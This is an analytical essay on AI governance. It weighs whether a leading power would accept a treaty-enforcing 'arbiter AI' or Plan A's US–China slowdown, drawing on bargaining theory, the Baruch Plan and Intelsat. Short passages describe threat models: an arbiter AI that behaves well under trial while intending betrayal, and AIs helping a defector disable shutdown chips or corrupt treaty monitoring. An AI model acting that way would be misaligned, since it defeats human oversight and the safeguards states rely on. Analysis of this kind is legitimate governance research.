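Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a joint slowdown, gives the American and Chinese governments different motives. In Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, the American government concludes after a series of alarming AI releases in the late 2020s that it has lost control of events. It can't slow its companies unilaterally, because its analysts insist that China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage, but a joint regime lets it regulate without falling behind. China has similar fears about the speed of change, social disruption and extinction. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

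The planners try to reassure each side that the other can't break the tie by cheating. They estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a country that hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them for military AI would need more than a decade to reach dominance.

Even if nobody cheats, the leader gives up its lead. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up with the frontier because he thinks a monopoly on AI would be terrible. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. If a deal carries that risk and the two sides split the prize equally, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning should sign only if it thinks a race has at least a 47 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people, so for him the deal is worth signing.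 A president who put the danger at 5 or 10 per cent, like the median AI researcher in the surveys that Gan cites, would refuse.

The president would also have to consider what happens if the deal breaks down. According to Friedman, the planners see a 48 per cent chance that it collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If a collapse would restart the race after China has drawn level, the leader should sign only if it puts the danger of a race at about 61 per cent or more. Destroying the new data centres, as Plan A provides, would return both sides' computing power to roughly its earlier level, but the leader couldn't take back the algorithms it had shared.

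Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, which would also slow the Chinese companies that build on their work, and then invite China to match the rules. This order would be easier for a leader to accept because Congress could repeal the rules if China did not follow.

### Would Beijing want the tie?

Friedman's main objection is that Plan A treats a shared danger as if it were an agreed bargain. China would find the deal attractive if it gained access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but American politicians would find those terms unacceptable. If the United States kept a decisive advantage, China would see the deal as containment.

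He also doubts the planners' expectation that China's leaders would sign once they understood what superintelligence could do. They might understand it and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger international one that exposed their research and constrained their military.

In the running example, the loser of a race gets nothing. But suppose China could lose and still keep an independent AI industry worth three-tenths of the prize to it, without reducing what the winner gets. Racing would then be worth 0.35 to China, and it would want a share of at least 0.39 to give up that independence. The leader still wants 0.71, so the two demands add up to 1.10, more than the whole prize, and no deal is possible. If both sides put the danger of a race at 50 per cent, China's demand would fall to 0.24 and the leader's to 0.44, and a deal would be easy to find. Friedman's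 objection is therefore strongest if Chinese leaders think the danger is moderate and that losing would leave their independence intact, though a winner with real dominance could take that independence away.

He also argues that a US president can't simply order the country into Plan A, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts decide property claims. He adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all supply parts of the chip industry and would demand something for their cooperation. The planners' own review also found that work on several necessary inspection systems had not started or was behind schedule.

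Friedman would start with a treaty that has narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, and a notice period before withdrawal. Such a treaty would preserve each side's ability to leave, which an arbiter AI removes, though the treaty's inspectors could build a record that makes an arbiter easier to trust later.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is equally doubtful about binding agreements and asks for less. He suggests that each country make its AI safer for the sake of its own security, and that officials exchange methods for detecting dangerous capabilities. He warns against trading safety measures for looser American chip controls, because measures adopted half-heartedly as a concession to another country won't solve a hard technical problem. That advice suits talks about testing methods, but an arbiter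 would need a bargain over shares, and chips would be an obvious thing to trade.

### Leading with allies

A leader that wants partners doesn't have to choose its main rival. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the signatories promised to protect AI supply chains and critical infrastructure together and set up working groups. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important suppliers to the chip industry, did not sign.

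Suppose allies raise the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent in return for a tenth of the prize. If the danger from the race stays at 20 per cent, leading the alliance is worth 0.65 to the leader, barely more than racing alone. A 75–25 split with its rival under an arbiter is worth 0.675. But if the leader used its stronger position to cut the danger to 15 per cent, the alliance would be worth 0.69, more than the arbiter. A leader can reasonably prefer allies if it believes that a bigger lead will let it reduce the danger and that it will use the lead to do so.

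The excluded rival may respond by stealing and sabotaging more, or by building its own bloc. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected to "exclusive groupings" the day after the signing.

Allies also get less protection from the leader than an arbiter would give them. Within about a day of the signing, the US Commerce Department published a rule requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to several countries, including Singapore, which had just signed the declaration. The rule exempts American companies, and the United States kept its power to set terms for its own partners.

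### Company promises in 2026

The leading companies made several commitments in 2026, and each kept the power to withdraw from them. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February the company changed this policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Only Anthropic could enforce the original pledge. An arbiter could have addressed the worry behind the change by holding competitors to the same pause.

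*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

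Evaluators would make it harder for a company to hide a danger, but a company that invites them in can presumably ask them to leave. The heads of three rival companies spoke in favour of restraint, which would matter if each had hesitated because they doubted the others, but none of them transferred control of a model or a data centre.

Both companies also stopped some work after the year's incidents with AI agents. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September announced a broader halt for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. These pauses delayed work and cost money, so they are better evidence than speeches that a leader will slow down for a danger it can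 see. But each company decided when to stop and kept the right to decide when to resume.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, so a signatory could drop it. It also did not bind the government, which kept all its existing powers over the companies.

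### Government promises in 2026

Trump has refused to slow AI down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and he told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He has also said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety regulations. But Frudd quotes him as saying "whoever wins SI wins", and he believes that the United States is ahead "by a lot", so he may see little value in sharing control of an arbiter.

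His government nevertheless held its first AI dialogue with China's in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), defined the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The agreement committed them to talks that either could end.

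They promised another exchange by November. Beforehand, Bessent said he wanted to share ways of testing advanced models and prevent misunderstandings, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting went ahead or produced anything. Guo thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had already reduced the chance of serious safety talks.

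The most substantial result came from Trump and Xi themselves. Bessent said that when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. He added that the agreement would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. VOA notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. With no text and no inspections, either country could abandon it without the other knowing.

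The principle they agreed on would also rule out an arbiter that could attack a treaty-breaker on its own authority. It would allow one that could only refuse to carry out a forbidden launch, because a human would still have to order every attack. But Xi's position, in the official Chinese account, is that AI should always remain "under human control", and even a veto that no president could override would be hard to reconcile with that.

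## Have leading powers given up an advantage to a shared authority before?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority whose punishments no government could veto. This is probably the closest a leading power has come to proposing an arbiter, but the talks failed. In the 1960s the United States did give part of a technological lead to a shared body, Intelsat, which ran the world's communications satellites but could not coerce anyone.

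### An authority that would own the uranium

The American offer began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the committee's consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the consultants' plan in March and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

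The consultants thought inspections alone could not stop a country from secretly using civilian plants to make weapons. The plan therefore called for an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb fuel (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research under its licence. The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain much advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A takes a similar precaution with data centres.

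The consultants put little weight on punishment. Enforcement relied mainly on openness and on American and Soviet cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. They also hoped that adding another isotope to reactor fuel, which they called denaturing, would make the fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once, and it has not worked. An arbiter AI that relied on a clear technical line between safe and dangerous AI could fail in the same way.

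### Control first, disarmament after

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and changed it. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He also wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to lose their veto in atomic matters. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within a year, which left too little time for debate.

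The parties would first agree on a system of control and bring it into operation. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full technical knowledge. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

The Soviet Union would have had to concede something much earlier, because one of the first steps was a survey of the world's uranium. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The plan asked it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what it wanted and then stop, having given up little.

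By contrast, the formal veto mattered little. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. The Authority had no force of its own, so its punishments depended on its members' willingness to fight. A veto would matter far more with an arbiter AI, which could itself enforce the agreement.

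### The Soviet reply

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their existing bombs within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that the proposal did not provide for inspections, and that Truman refused to "throw away our gun" without assurances.

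Only the United States had bombs, so one side would be exposed whether disarmament or control came first. If disarmament came first, the United States would lose its monopoly and have to trust Soviet promises. If control came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while the Americans kept their bombs. Inspectors would have needed enough access to rule out a secret Soviet programme, and Soviet leaders considered that much access dangerous in itself.

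Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes what followed as a debate "in name only", in which neither side moved for six months. A US government history on OSTI, the energy department's research archive, reports that a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country was not interested in the proposals. The Soviet position shifted on one point. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union would have kept its veto.

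In late December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a forum essay, the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

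### Was the offer sincere?

Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were, partly because some were more sincere than others. There is good evidence that the consultants believed in their plan. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to let it go forward. The preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the 1970s, calls it an "early, serious attempt" at international control.

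Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians now think Baruch was at most weakly committed to a deal. On one reading, he offered the largest concessions he considered safe and preferred no agreement to one that went further, because without an agreement the United States would keep its lead. Shane Maddock, a historian they cite, suggests that Baruch may have designed the plan as "an obvious propaganda ploy". By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating for appearances. The ten-to-nothing vote helped with that, and when Truman accepted Baruch's resignation, he called the vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal.

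There is less doubt that the Soviet Union was insincere. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

A sincere offer might not have succeeded either, because neither government feared an arms race enough. Stalin didn't seem to fear the bomb's effects and expected to catch up. Many American officials thought depending on international control was more dangerous than competing. In the running example's terms, they put the arbiter's chance of failure (f) above the race's chance of disaster (d). Suppose a leader sees a 95 per cent chance of winning, a 5 per cent chance that a race ends in disaster and a 10 per cent chance that the shared authority fails. It would need slightly more than the whole prize to consent.

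American confidence rested partly on a bad forecast. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Groves controlled much of the secret information, which helped him win arguments and persuade Truman that the monopoly would last. A president who expected a four-year lead would have had more reason to make a deal early. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better information would have been enough. They think a deal needed very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a less ambitious Soviet Union.

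Even the talks threatened the American lead, because they could have revealed how few bombs the United States had or that it was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium. The Soviet secret police had already translated an official American account of the bomb project and printed 30,000 copies, and the translation helped Soviet scientists. A leading AI developer or state would face a similar problem if it had to explain its systems to a rival in order to design an arbiter.

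### Intelsat

In 1962, sixteen years after Baruch's speech, the United States again led in a technology it considered strategic, communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends Intelsat as a model for building AGI, describes how the United States came to share that lead. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and put the first man in space, but it was behind in communications satellites. That year Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries.

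Washington decided on an international satellite system before it had consulted other countries or seriously planned how one would work. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own network, which would have served mainly rich countries. Sharing the system made it more valuable, because other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them. Each country also had one vote in the international body that reserved radio frequencies.

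The running example leaves out those benefits. In it, a leader certain to win a harmless race would refuse anything less than the whole prize. But if a shared system is worth twice as much as a national one, the leader gains from any share above half.

In 1964, two years after Congress acted, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed temporary agreements creating Intelsat. The Americans had kept the talks small, partly because they expected the UN to favour one vote per country. Intelsat's votes depended on each country's estimated use of the system. The estimate was based on international telephone traffic but also counted long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent.

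Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a majority that included votes from members other than the United States worth at least 12.5 per cent of the total. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay them but not block them permanently. The United States still needed allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

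The Europeans accepted these terms because they couldn't build a rival system and because the Americans promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, when everyone expected the American lead to be smaller. The American negotiators tried to make the temporary terms last as long as possible, and meanwhile chose the kind of satellite the system would use. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the United States could not hold more than 40 per cent of the vote, however much it used the system. COMSAT lost its management role by 1979, and countries gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had grown and the Cold War had ended.

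### What writers on AI take from the two cases

Forethought concludes that a leader can share an important technology and still get what it wants. It suggests starting with a few allies, giving the United States the most votes and postponing the hardest questions. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Will MacAskill draws heavily on Intelsat and adds the aim of making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

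AI differs from satellites in ways that could help or hinder such a project. Allies might be satisfied with a small share of AI's much larger gains, and the United States depends on some of them for chips, which gives them more bargaining power. But AI has far more military uses, so the United States may be less willing to share it. Forethought also notes that the United States would be less likely to give up later influence in exchange for early control if it expected its lead to grow. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with several member countries could hardly keep the technology from spreading.

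Writers who study the Baruch Plan tend to draw warnings from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals won't accept as fair a plan that locks in one country's lead. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. Hatz considers the Baruch Plan useful despite its failure, because it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and because it helps to learn which policies would not work for AI.

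### Ikenberry's theory of self-binding

Intelsat's early terms fit a broader theory from the political scientist John Ikenberry. In *After Victory* (2001), he writes that a state that has won a major war can dominate the others, go home, or use its power to build an order that they accept as legitimate. He argues that the third choice can be in its own interest, since power fades and institutions can outlast it. The leader accepts limits on how it uses its power, and in return weaker states agree to take part instead of resisting. A leader that waited until it had weakened would get worse terms, and the leader in an AI race faces the same timing problem.

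Ikenberry's main case is the settlement after 1945. The United States helped set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and later joined NATO. Its allies gained a say in its decisions and some protection against being dominated or abandoned. Ikenberry thinks promises of such protection are more believable from democracies, because other governments can watch and influence their open politics. Leaving the institutions also becomes harder as states build their policies around them. He sees the survival of these institutions after the Cold War as evidence for the theory.

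In a 2001 review of the book in the journal *International Security*, Randall Schweller doubted that institutions could restrain a very powerful state when its interests changed. He gave more weight to the Soviet threat, which made America's allies want its leadership and gave the United States a reason to treat them well. The record since 1945 partly supports his doubts about institutions. In 1971, without the IMF's approval, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which broke up the postwar currency system. The United States still has enough votes to block the IMF's most important decisions, although its share has roughly halved.

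### How close are these cases to an arbiter AI?

The table compares the shared bodies with an arbiter AI like Consensus-1, the treaty enforcer in *AI 2027*.

| Shared body | Could it coerce the leader? | Could the leader leave? | How long did the leader expect its lead to last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in the Baruch Plan | Only through other states, after the United States had given up its bombs | Yes, cheaply in the early stages | Estimates ran from 4 to 20 years |
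| Intelsat | No | Yes | It expected the lead to shrink |
| Institutions after 1945 | No | Yes, at a growing cost | Ikenberry's leader expects to weaken |
| Arbiter AI | Yes | No, once the handover is complete | Estimates vary, and some expect permanent dominance |

The United States joined the institutions it could leave. The one plan that would have left it open to punishment put that stage last, and the talks ended long before reaching it. This history gives little reason to trust a leader's promise to accept the final stage of a handover, though it doesn't prove that leaders would always refuse. In 1946 nobody could build an enforcer that acted without governments, and the consultants' Authority would have depended on staff and soldiers from rival countries. A leader that could inspect an arbiter AI and trust it might judge the risk differently.

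Ikenberry's reasoning also weakens if the leader expects to stay ahead permanently, because it would have no later decline to insure against. A second atomic arsenal adds little once a country can retaliate against any attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI stops adding to a state's power. A leader that expected permanent dominance would need another reason to sign, such as fear of losing control of its own AI, and none of these cases tests that motive. A leader that expected its rivals to catch up would have to bind them before they grew stronger, which is the problem of shifting power that the political scientist Robert Powell studied.

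Intelsat is weak evidence about a deal between rivals, because its founding members were the United States and friendly countries. The Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce such an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

We can't infer from one failed negotiation how likely the next is to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan a single observation and warn that historians know less about the Soviet side than the American one. They suggest studying how people changed their minds instead of relying on the outcome. For example, in July 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, wanted to make the Soviet Union liberalise before any cooperation on the bomb. By September he had dropped that demand and proposed a pact in which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, while Britain and the United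 States would share peaceful atomic technology and promise not to use the bomb. He was about to retire, so the proposal carried little risk for him.

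## Why might a leader refuse, or sign and then defect?

Plan A proposes a joint slowdown by the United States and China. Friedman reports that individual members of its team put the chance of governments adopting it at 3 to 15 per cent, and Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. Agreeing to an arbiter AI, which Plan A reaches only at the end, is an even bigger commitment for a leader. The leader could refuse at the start, break the agreement while the arbiter is still too weak to enforce it, or cheat after enforcement begins.

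### Reasons not to sign

Overconfidence alone can rule out a deal. A leader that is almost sure of winning and sees little danger in racing may prefer competing to any shared authority, as many American officials did in 1946. Better information might correct the leader's beliefs, but it doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, which made war more likely because Britain was unwilling to satisfy them. Inspections might similarly make a leader less willing to share control, by showing that its rival is weaker than it had feared, or more hostile.

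The rival may be overconfident too. A critic of the AI Futures Project notes that China leads the United States in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, and doubts that it would accept an extremely invasive treaty to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the party falling behind generally has more reason to want one than the party in the lead. That is a fair answer about China, but it implies that the leader is harder to persuade.

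Leaders may also distrust the arbiter. In the running example, racing is worth 0.64 to a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning, so a promised share of 0.75 is attractive only if the arbiter's chance of failure is below about 15 per cent. The parties could expose clumsy mistakes by trying out the arbiter on minor disputes for several years, but they can't rehearse the case that matters most, in which a superpower uses all its AI to break free. An arbiter that meant to betray them would also have good reason to behave well during the trial.

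A leader would have to give up sovereignty permanently, before knowing which disputes would arise. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two countries' leaders bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. The critic objects that the plan has no way to settle such disputes short of the two countries destroying each other's computing power, and that any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. The team member answers that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race. An arbiter AI could supply the missing procedure, but the two governments would first have to agree on its rules, knowing that neither could change them later.

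A leader also has to survive politically. In *AI 2027*, neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. Powell's article models a state with two factions, where whichever holds power takes the larger share of the country's wealth. If fighting improves the ruling faction's chance of staying in power, it may fight even though the country as a whole would do better by settling.

In the running example, suppose the party in power enjoys 80 per cent of whatever the country gains and the party out of power 20 per cent. The ruling party has a 70 per cent chance of keeping power if the country races and wins, but only a 50 per cent chance if it signs a treaty that its opponents call a surrender. Racing is then worth 0.40 to the party, while a 75 per cent share under the arbiter is worth 0.34. To match the value of racing, the party would need the country to get 88 per cent of the prize, but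 the follower will concede no more than 82 per cent. If both parties backed the treaty, neither could call it a surrender, but the opposition has little reason to give up its best argument before an election.

### A promise that stops paying

A leader can sign sincerely and still change its mind. If it is promised 0.75 of the prize and the arbiter has a 10 per cent chance of failing, it expects 0.675 of the prize from signing, slightly more than the 0.64 it expects from racing. But while engineers build the arbiter, the leader's own AI improves and its safety research succeeds, so its expected share from racing may rise above 0.675.

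| Leader's chance of winning | Chance that racing ends in disaster | Value of racing | Smallest share that keeps the leader in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 5% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | More than the whole prize |

Either change alone would make this leader defect, and after both, no share would keep it in the deal. Success in safety research, one of the deal's purposes, tempts the leader to defect as much as a larger lead does. A safer arbiter wouldn't solve the problem, because even one with no chance of failure would deliver only 0.75.

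The follower can foresee this. Its expected payoff from signing is 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225, if the leader keeps its word, and 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, if the leader defects once its lead is overwhelming. Racing at once would give it 0.16, so it should sign only if it thinks the chance of defection is below about 37 per cent.

Powell shows why bargains of this kind can fail even when both sides know everything about each other. In his model, two states divide a new pie each period, and one of them is about to grow stronger. The declining state could fight now, while its chances are still good, so it wants compensation for holding back. The rising state can offer all of the present pie, but it can't credibly promise much of the later ones, because once it is strong it will keep at least as much as it could win by fighting. If the present pie plus the declining state's expected share of later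 ones is worth less to it than an immediate war, it attacks.

The bargain breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the running example, an arbiter preserves 0.90 of the prize on average and a race preserves 0.80, so the surplus is 0.10. The leader's prospects from racing rise from 0.64 to 0.90, a shift of 0.26. Even if the danger stayed at 20 per cent, the shift would be 0.12, still more than the surplus. At that level of danger, the deal could hold if the leader's chance of winning rose by at most 12.5 percentage points. Many forecasts of AI progress imply larger changes within a year.

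Powell argues that several other obstacles to peace are the same problem. If rivals draw lots for a prize they can't divide, for example, the loser may refuse to accept the result. He compares this with binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a lawsuit only if the loser can't still go to court.

He also describes how the burden of keeping a deal can lead a party to break it. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that paying for nuclear deterrence indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Policing an AI agreement looks much cheaper. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The larger loss is the AI progress that both sides postpone. Once delay had reduced the value of the prize by about 11 per cent,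 the two sides together would gain nothing by waiting for the arbiter.

### Giving up power instead of promising to share

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, replies that a rising state doesn't have to rely on promises, because it can give up some of what would make it strong. He adds military resources to the bargaining, so that each offer divides both the territory and the means of fighting for it. In this model war never occurs, however large or fast the expected shift in power. His examples of states conceding power include the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The concession has to be large enough, though. Another of his examples is the French prime minister's order of 30 July 1914 to withdraw troops 10 kilometres from the German border, and Germany still declared war on France four days later.

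A leading AI power could apply the idea by transferring chips to its rival so that its lead never became decisive. This works as long as racing is more dangerous than the arbiter. Once the danger of racing has fallen to 5 per cent and the arbiter still has a 10 per cent chance of failing, a race is worth 0.95 to the two sides together and the arbiter only 0.90. Transferring chips can then change who is tempted to leave, but at least one side will always gain by leaving. The leader would have to put its power where neither side could use it, or accept an arrangement in which leaving destroyed part of the prize. For the leader in the table's last row, leaving would have to destroy about a quarter of the prize.

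Chadefaux expects such bargains to fail when third parties are involved, domestic politics interferes, or the sources of power are also valuable for other reasons. His basic model assumes that weapons are useful only in war. AI chips are different, since a country that gave them up would lose much of its economy along with its military potential. He also finds that bargaining over the sources of power can fail if one state cares more about the future than the other, as may well be the case with an elected president and a ruling party that expects to stay in office for decades.

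### Swapping chips in step

*AI 2027* addresses the problem by having both countries replace their chips at the same pace with ones that run only the arbiter. Powell's condition limits the size of each step. Under a 75–25 split, the leader stays in the deal as long as its chance of winning a renewed race is at most 84 per cent, and the follower stays as long as that chance is at least 72 per cent. If the leader replaces a small batch of chips first and its chance drops from 80 to 77 per cent, neither side gains by leaving, and the follower can then catch up by replacing a batch of its own.

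The method depends on power changing gradually. Powell shows that trouble arises when a small concession brings a sudden jump in strength, as when a state acquires a mountain pass or a ridge that dominates the land around it. AI may have a similar threshold at the point where a system can do AI research without people. If one side crossed it between two batches, the step size would no longer matter.

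The last batches are also harder than the first because hidden chips become more important. When 98 per cent of the world's chips run the arbiter, a country that has hidden 1.5 per cent controls three-quarters of the chips that don't. By then the arbiter should be able to act against that country, but only if the converted chips can be used rather than left idle.

### Hardware as a trusted third party

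People who don't trust each other often use an intermediary. A house buyer pays a deposit to a solicitor, who releases it only when the seller has met the conditions. Tamper-resistant hardware could play this role before an arbiter AI exists. In Plan A, as Tom Davidson describes it in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, American chips keep working only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same from the United States. A country that catches its rival cheating can shut down the rival's chips by withholding the messages.

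A monitoring chip has a much simpler job than the arbiter. It doesn't have to interpret a treaty or judge anyone's intentions, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Astral Codex Ten says that technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one or two years. In the years between signing and enforcement, such hardware could keep the leader's gains from defecting too small to make it leave.

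However, the party that the hardware is supposed to restrain also holds it. Davidson warns that a defector might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism or corrupt the monitoring equipment, perhaps with the help of millions of AIs as capable as human experts. He suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to look for weaknesses in these systems, but acknowledges that engineers have to look for them to strengthen the equipment. Friedman adds that each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the other side's declaration of what it owned.

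A rival could use a working lock as a weapon. The critic of the AI Futures Project imagines that China depends less on AI chips than the United States does, and so gains by cutting off everyone's computing power over an unrelated quarrel. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable American president would do this. A leader that finds this risk more definite than the risk from AI could reasonably refuse the lock.

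### Agreements with a planned end

The leader would give up less sovereignty under a temporary agreement. Suppose the parties build an arbiter to enforce a ten-year truce, without settling final shares, and race again afterwards. Safety research during the truce cuts the danger of racing from 20 to 5 per cent, and the arbiter has its usual 10 per cent chance of failing. If the leader still has an 80 per cent chance of winning when the truce ends, the truce is worth 0.68 to the leader and 0.17 to the follower, and both do better than if they raced now. If the follower has caught up by then, the truce is worth only 0.43 to the leader. The leader should sign only if it expects to keep at least a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the follower only if it expects the leader's chance to be no higher than about 81 per cent.

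The parties would therefore have to plan for the end of the deal as carefully as the deal itself. Plan A partly does this by having each country keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage". Davidson reports that the reserve matches each country's holdings before the deal, with 80 per cent in the United States and 8 per cent in China, while the working stock in 2040 is 35 per cent American and 20 per cent Chinese. If the deal ended and both sides destroyed their working chips, the American advantage in computing power would rise from less than two to one back to ten to one. But China would keep the shared algorithms and probably the latest chip technology, and Davidson thinks its industrial strength could then make it dominant.

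A fixed end date for the arbiter gives each side a reason to prepare for the next race, by hoarding research results or training staff, and to restart the race slightly early. A larger weakness is that the arbiter can't guarantee anything after it retires. The leader is more willing to sign because the arrangement isn't permanent, but permanence is what made the leader's promise believable to the follower.

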